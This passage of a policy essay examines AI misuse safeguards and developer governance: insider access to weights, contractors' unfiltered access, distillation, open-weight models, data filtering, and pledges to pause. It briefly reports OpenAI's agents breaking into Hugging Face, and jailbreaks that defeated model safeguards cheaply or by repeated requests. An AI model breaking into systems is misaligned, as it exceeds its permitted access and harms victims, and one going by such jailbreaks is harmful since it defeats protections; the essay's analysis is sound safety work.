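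Stein-Perlman called the exclusion dubious. It covers anyone who has, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights", which is probably a lot of people. It also helps outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's computer has the same access as the employee. RAND makes the same connection, and treats protection against insiders as a central aim of SL3. So even if Anthropic can stop the criminal groups it lists, it claims only part of SL3. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

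The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. If each of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else do so, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 26% with 300 people and 3% with 30. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens for this reason, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

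Anthropic's reasoning works if the thief keeps the copy, since one person with an unguarded model adds little to the total risk. It fails if the thief publishes or sells the weights, because then anyone can use them. A published copy is worse in one respect than a universal jailbreak, because the developer can repair a jailbreak but can't recall the weights. Anthropic therefore needed to justify the exclusion by arguing that insiders would be unlikely to share what they stole, but the changelog doesn't include that argument.

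In its scaling policy of July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, but does not reverse the exclusion. It calls for protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, only once models can automate the work of top research teams. Even then, this is only a recommendation to the whole industry. For the models that now worry Anthropic, the recommendation mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft", which sounds closer to SL2 than to SL3. Anthropic does plan to have AI search its internal records for suspicious behavior by staff, with a target date of January 2027.

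### Contractors with unfiltered access

Insiders can also misuse a model without touching its weights. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, and about 50,000 people had unfiltered access, according to The Next Web. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many of those firms could not have screened out even people seeking to make known weapons. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the firms.

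Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. Sixty-two conversations looked high-risk, not counting work by Anthropic's own teams and deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though the search would have missed any disguised request the model didn't recognize.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors did not need a jailbreak. Red-teaming the public product would not have revealed either gap.

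### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the country's cybersecurity agency warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The original developer cannot control the copy's safeguards.

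Classifiers probably give some protection against someone training a copy of a model on its answers, because the copy cannot learn from answers that were blocked. They help most with narrow subjects such as dangerous viruses and less with hacking, since a copy that learns to program well from harmless answers has learned much of what an attacker needs.

Rivals can also learn how to build a comparable model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that training methods, unlike weights, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Even perfect protection of the weights would therefore preserve a developer's lead only temporarily.

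### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The four-month estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can train for public tests, intentionally or not.

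For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing body, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

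The safeguards on DeepSeek's model barely slowed AISI down. The model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. Running it through the simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models.

Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write attacks on the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and they would have needed only one click from the victim.

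### Why safeguards may only buy time

These gaps support an argument that safeguards on hosted models can delay catastrophic misuse but not prevent it:

1. Safeguards on a hosted model stop only people who use that model.
2. Within months, some open-weight model will have the same dangerous ability.
3. Its safeguards will be easy to remove, and nobody can withdraw it after release.
4. People who want to cause mass harm will be able to get that model and run it.
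5. So safeguards on the hosted model keep the ability from those people only for the months in between.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is well supported for the past two years, but it may not hold for every ability. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, and its tests did not cover biology. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match the September release of GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027. The second premise also depends on a few companies, which could decide to keep a dangerous model private.

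The third premise is true of today's models, though perhaps not of future ones. As for the fourth, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more useful against them. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models within about a year, so this obstacle does not last long.

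So the argument is fairly strong for hacking and less certain for biology. By the same reasoning, theft matters even if a competitor will soon publish something similar, because a thief who publishes the weights removes the delay. Some developers also conclude from this argument that low marginal risk can justify weaker safeguards.

### What the delay is worth

Suppose that unrestricted access to some ability would add 100 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that hold it back for six months prevent 50 deaths and then stop helping. But if defenders use those six months to halve the danger, their work prevents another 50 deaths in every later year. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on what defenders do in that time.

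AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. This argument works well for software, because a fix that reaches users protects them against every later model that exploits the same flaw. But attackers can move faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Attackers can also learn about flaws from the fixes, as the attacker in Epoch AI's Firefox result did. For biology, six months might be enough to tighten DNA order screening, but hardly enough to develop and stockpile vaccines against a range of possible agents.

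Another reply is that the newest abilities matter most. If open-weight models stay the same distance behind hosted ones, the most dangerous models will always have safeguards, and defenders will always have better tools than anyone relying on an open-weight model. This helps in hacking, where attackers and defenders compete and the side with the better model often wins. It helps less when an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Once an open-weight model can guide a small team through making a pandemic virus, safeguards on a more capable hosted model offer little protection.

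### Protections that survive in open models

The third premise would fail if developers could build a protection into the weights that attackers can't easily remove. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Attackers can quickly undo refusal training, which only teaches a model to withhold such material, but they would have to teach a filtered model the material itself.

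Filtering dangerous text out of training data may work better than Clymer and colleagues expected in May 2025. For *Deep Ignorance*, published later that year, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. These models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier protections had mostly failed within a few dozen steps of hostile training. An attacker would have to find and prepare that much text, the equivalent of over 2,000 books.

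Filtering worked less well in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. It reduced a model's advantage over random guessing by a third on questions about weapons, with little effect on the model's other abilities. The difference between the two studies suggests that filtering's effectiveness depends heavily on how thorough the filter is.

In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, and found that filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This matters because a method that weakened with scale would be useless for the models that cause concern.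 But the models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

Filtering has two limits that larger experiments are unlikely to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with the right papers could therefore get help understanding them, and a more capable model would presumably give better help. Filtering also suits only subjects that a developer can separate from the rest. A company can leave out most of the literature on enhancing viruses and still sell a useful model, but it can't leave out programming, which is most of what a hacker needs.

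A well-resourced group could also pay for the extra training. So filtering would probably stop the novices that most frameworks focus on, but not a state program or a large company. The developer can't repair the model after release, so it would have to test the filtering beforehand by letting red-teamers retrain the model as an attacker would.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match. AISI points out that organizations can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Safety researchers, including those at AISI, need weights for some kinds of work. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed those affected the risk of depending on a hosted model.

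Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face has far more expertise than most organizations that attackers target, so its successful defence doesn't show that others could do the same.

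Mistral told Axios that it objects to a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That objection is the best reason not to respond to the risk by banning open-weight models. Companies with exclusive control of very capable AI could abuse it, and outsiders would struggle to find out. But this is a reason to have strong open-weight models, not to publish every ability as soon as it exists. A developer could filter out the most dangerous biology and publish the rest. Filtering works poorly for hacking, so there the developer could give defenders early access and release the weights after they have had time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

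## Whether developers' promises to hold back can be relied on

The fourth condition for a credible plan is that the developer keeps its safeguards in force even when they drive customers to a competitor. A promise to do so is a credible commitment if the developer will still have a reason to honor it when that is costly. Sincerity is not enough, because investors and rivals may later give the people who made the promise good reasons to break it.

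### Why one company's pledge is weak

Suppose companies A and B are each about to train a model that neither can yet make safe. Each can pause or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by holding back. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

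If A promises to pause, it still gains 1 by breaking the promise, so B has no reason to believe it. Now suppose A would also lose 2 by breaking the promise, because staff would leave and governments would stop trusting it. Pausing is then A's better choice, so the promise is credible. But B, which has promised nothing, still races and now gets 4 instead of 1. A has avoided building a dangerous model but has given B the lead.

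A conditional pledge works better. If A promises to pause only while B does, and can see what B is doing, B gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so B pauses. A still needs the penalty, or it would race as soon as B paused. The pledge also fails if A cannot see what B is doing, or if B thinks the danger is exaggerated and would rather both companies race than both pause.

### The pause pledge and its removal

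Anthropic made the best-known unilateral pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures for them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

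In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this clause, though in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

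On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether in version 3.0, without invoking the exception. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards and changed the starting point for future ones. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding requirements and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with modest requirements and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

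The new policy makes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

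These promises resemble the conditional pledge in the example, but they do little about misuse. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a small team create a new pathogen would not count unless it also crossed that threshold. For such a model, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to do even this. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in cases the policy does not list.

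### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

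This is a good argument when a less careful rival is close behind, but every company can use it. If three companies each reason that the other two will go ahead, all three will go ahead, even if all three would have accepted a joint pause. Anthropic also assumes, without offering evidence in the policy, that its work at the frontier improves safety more than its competition reduces it by speeding up everyone else.

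Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objects to rigid commitments in general, because a company has to make them before it knows the circumstances and may find that keeping them does little for safety. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached abilities that Anthropic's leaders thought might be less than two years away. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. He also thought the policy distorted the company's judgement, because staff knew that declaring a model dangerous would have severe consequences, which gave them a reason to conclude that it was safe.

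He does not rule out a future pause. But in the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, some of which would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right about those rivals, even a conditional pledge would fail, because they would rather race than have everyone stop.

Karnofsky's experience is also some evidence for binding requirements. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without the policy, because the requirement made many busy teams cooperate. He concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable targets. That is sensible management, but it bases the target on what the company can achieve, and the danger may require more. The commitments Anthropic retained in February were largely ones it was already meeting.

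### Had people relied on the pledge?

The critics' case rests on what Anthropic's staff had told people. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the main exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026). When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

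Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had described where the policy's lines were and had not promised that Anthropic would never move them. This is consistent with his original wording. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would stop, and no one can predict that from a line the company can move on reaching it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, asked when the commitments had become "subject to a favourable environment". He said Anthropic had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that there had been no single moment of decision, and that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. He conceded that Anthropic and its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound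 much firmer than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He accepted that the pledge had played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

Karnofsky has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Such accounts would help to establish how much harm the reversal did, but the main point does not depend on them. A voluntary pledge is credible only because breaking it hurts the company, largely through people's anger and distrust. Anthropic benefited from the pledge for more than two years before any pause fell due. If the reversal does Anthropic little harm, other companies will learn that they can break their own pledges without serious consequences.

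Some critics do not want the pledge back. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to break a promise. He now treats its commitments as statements of intent, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. GovAI was less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

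### Clauses about competitors

The other leading developers also allow for rivals with weaker safeguards. They base this on marginal risk. Suppose a competitor releases a model without safeguards, and people using it cause 90 expected deaths a year. If a second company released an equally capable model without safeguards, its absolute risk would be about as high, but its marginal risk would come only from people who would not have used the competitor's model, perhaps 10 deaths a year.

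*Updating our Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains OpenAI's clause for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The table compares that clause with the other two companies' current rules.

| Developer | When rivals' weaker safeguards count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
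| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whenever it judges whether the remaining misuse risk of a released model is acceptable | None specific to rivals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | When industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of its case for going ahead | Compare itself with rivals; explain the benefits; report its efforts to get regulation; obtain board and trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role |

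OpenAI's last condition, that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's, is easy to meet if the rival is careless enough. FAR.AI's toolkit broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, so a safeguard that cost $100 to break would be more protective. The main constraint is that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has.

Google DeepMind's version is the loosest of the three. The company treats rivals' safeguards as one of several considerations in an ordinary release decision, and writes that if similar models have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It doesn't promise to announce when this consideration has decided the outcome, so outsiders may never find out.

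Anthropic does not plan to lower its existing protections when rivals have weaker ones. It uses marginal risk to justify going ahead without the stronger safeguards it recommends to the industry. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when it considers its own contribution small. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, which makes it harder for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a dangerous model by citing a competitor. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played such a role, and the two executives have an obvious interest in finding that it has not.

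Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can accurately compare their own models and safeguards with those of competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a competitor may wrongly conclude that they have none. Even with perfect information, dropping safeguards against misuse is harmless only if attackers know about a competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone.

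Small additions also accumulate. If ten companies each decide that 10 extra deaths a year are too few to matter, together they add 100, which is more than the first unprotected model caused. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also suggest that some courts might reject the argument that a small addition doesn't matter. They compare it to the case of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

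### What the companies have done when restraint was costly

Developers have retreated from their commitments several times. Besides dropping its pledge, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before Opus 4 had to meet it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added their competitor clauses in 2025; their first frameworks had nothing similar. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said AI companies break promises to do something safe and expensive "as soon as the bill comes due", and he could recall only one exception.

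The best evidence against such a sweeping claim is the two-week training pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety until then. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks".

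Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic did not follow. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

It is less clear that OpenAI kept its framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for safeguards. While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it continued some training and testing of the model under the stricter controls. It restarted its main large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating and described what the safeguards had to achieve. OpenAI could reply that the promise did not apply until the rating was final, but on that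 reading a company could avoid a halt by taking longer over the rating.

Restraint was also easier than usual in this case. OpenAI had just had a public accident, so carrying on as before would have been damaging too, and the interruption lasted only weeks. The episode shows that a large developer will accept some delay when the danger is visible and the failure is its own. It is weaker evidence that a developer would pause for six months with no accident to explain the delay and a rival about to take the lead.

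Developers have been more willing to restrict access to a model than to stop building it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards only to selected partners, and OpenAI first offered Astra to a small group. A restricted release costs some revenue, but the company keeps its technical lead and can still use the model itself. A promise to restrict access is therefore more believable than a promise to pause. It is also more useful against misuse, because most attackers need a developer to give them access to its model. A pause matters more for dangers that arise during development, such as theft of the weights or a model that escapes its developer's control.

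### Proposals for joint limits

If unilateral pledges are weak because rivals can exploit them, the remedy is for all leading companies to accept the same limits. On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

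The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused them of "softpedaling" the danger. But companies cannot currently verify whether their rivals have stopped, which weakens conditional pledges, and the tools the signers want would address that problem. The letter is also modest evidence of what staff would accept. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed it.

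In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei prefers legislation but opposes a general pause. In June, he argued that governments should regulate frontier models as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, letting governments block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

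A law would penalize both companies in the example for racing, so neither would have to trust the other. This makes Amodei's plan the strongest of the three main proposals on paper, but it would not bind developers in other countries, and some of the best open-weight models come from China. The plan's waiting period is aimed at AI that speeds up AI research, so the tests and the power to block training would matter more against misuse. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had defended Fable's suspension, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. That could happen if only the largest companies could afford to comply. This risk is a reason to limit the rules to the most capable models, but it does not reduce the underlying problem.

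Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30 that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

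A common measure of capability would help companies check on each other. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan offered to collaborate on one, but he argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Two models with the same perplexity could also pose very different misuse risks, because filtering dangerous biology out of the training data can make a model much safer while barely changing how well it predicts text in general. Limits meant to prevent misuse would therefore need tests of the dangerous abilities themselves.

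Competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves about limiting their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

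Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or delay a cheaper rival. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods and reports of jailbreaks. An agreement to stop training above some level is much closer to what competition law exists to prevent, so the objection is stronger against Altman and Brockman's proposal than against Amodei's. Companies do not need such an agreement when a government sets the limit.

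Some critics doubt that a company can sincerely ask for limits while competing as hard as it can. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pledge. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

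The statement concerns the race to build self-improving AI, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's classifiers fail to stop terrorists. Racing also does not prove that the company's warnings are insincere. In the two-company example, A races even though it would prefer a joint pause, and it would have good reason to campaign for one in the meantime. But a company that did not want a pause could race and campaign in the same way if it expected the campaign to fail. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when restraint requires a sacrifice, for instance if the company supports a specific bill that would delay its own next model, or stops before its rivals have agreed to stop and lets inspectors verify it.

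## Who checks the safeguards: outside review and law

Ordinary users and the people a successful attack would harm cannot see how often a classifier fails. They have to rely on someone who has looked, so the fifth condition for a credible plan is that outsiders can check the safeguards.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | What the public learns | After a bad result |
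|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | Whatever the company has looked for | The company | What the company chooses, above any legal minimum | The company decides |
| Test by an invited outsider | The model, and as much about its safeguards as the company shares | A government, a nonprofit or the company | What the tester and the company have agreed | The company decides |
| Review of the company's whole argument | The evidence and reasoning behind a release | The company or the reviewer's own funders | The reviewer's opinion, without confidential details | Bad publicity, unless the company has promised more |
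| Regulator able to block release | What the law entitles it to demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | What the law allows | No release until the regulator is satisfied |

A test and a review of the whole safety argument find different faults. If an outside team attacks a model for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, that is good evidence about the classifiers. But the team has not checked whether the classifiers run on every route to the model, how many employees could copy the weights, or whether the company has underestimated how much the model helps attackers. A reviewer of the whole argument can examine all of these, but must usually take the test results on trust.

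### Testing by the British and American institutes

Developers don't pay the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, CAISI, which gives these bodies an advantage over the private evaluators that OpenAI and Google DeepMind hired.

Neither body can stop a release. The British institute made early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic did not have to delay the launch. Going ahead may have been reasonable, since the institute had broken every earlier system it tested, but the decision was Anthropic's alone. When the US government did take Fable offline, it used export controls, which were not designed for judging safeguards.

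The public also learns only part of what these testers find. The British institute publishes its own reports, and in December 2026 it named the two OpenAI models that had broken into its hardest test network. But when it reported that one model took 10 minutes to jailbreak and another took seven hours, it did not name either, so customers could not tell whose safeguards were weak. CAISI's opinion that Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" reached the public through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in passing it on.

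Developers also give outside testers access voluntarily. A company that dislikes one set of results can share less the next time, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism.

### Anthropic's rules for external reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Reports are self-reports, but demanding ones. GovAI's researchers wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. For each threat, Anthropic analyzes the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also has to report noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report. Self-reports can contain damaging news. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors.

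Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of these reports. Under the policy it adopted in July 2026, a reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who do the review, and their superiors, may not have one either, and may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, though the rules don't cover who pays for the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

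Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. It may not withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive. But it may divide a report among several specialists, and then perhaps no outsider would read all of it. Reviewers publish their opinion of the report's reasoning, identify the claims they dispute, and say whether the redactions in the public version hide anything important to those disputes. They must not reveal confidential information, though they are free to criticize how Anthropic treated them.

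These are good rules, but Anthropic has to apply them only in narrow circumstances. It must get an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. As with Anthropic's promises to delay, "highly capable" refers only to automating AI research. So Anthropic could redact half the biology chapter of a report on a model that helps design pathogens, and it would not need an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

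External review also comes late in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first and then send it to the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their opinion could therefore arrive more than five weeks after the executives approve the report. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust review the report. It doesn't promise any particular action if a reviewer concludes that the risk is too high.

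About once a year, an outside reviewer separately checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, which would reveal a late report but not a weak classifier.

GovAI concludes that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". Anthropic says this is because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for outside review. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organizations would encourage people to create them. Anthropic's explanation also doesn't show why the trigger for outside review should be so narrow. If Anthropic can find a qualified reviewer for a model that automates research, it can probably find one for a model that helps people make weapons.

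Limited access restricted what outside reviewers could conclude about Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. They had no hazard analysis to read, so they could show that the published argument was weak but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had a better one.

### The secrecy problem

If a developer published every successful jailbreak, attackers could start where its testers had stopped. But the public mainly needs to know how long a jailbreak took to find, how skilled the finder was, how much dangerous help it unlocked and how fast the company fixed it. A company can usually publish all of that without describing the method, which is what attackers want.

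Some important findings are harder to share because they could help attackers. If a developer wrote that its classifiers were weak on one family of toxins, attackers would know where to look. The usual answer is redaction. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the full text for five years.

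Readers of a redacted document can't tell whether a blacked-out passage would have helped terrorists, exposed a trade secret unrelated to safety, or embarrassed the company. Someone who reads both the redacted and full versions can, which is the best argument for giving some outsiders full access. They can then tell the public whether the redactions are justified without revealing the redacted material.

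MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill would have let the state attorney general read each developer's full safety protocol, while the public got a redacted version. Under the final law, developers report instead to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules requiring developers to send it further documents, including their safety frameworks.

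Employees can also check whether what a developer publishes is true. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. But lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The people who had unfiltered access to Claude for eleven months were contractors, and some of them might have noticed that the filters were missing.

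### What California and New York require

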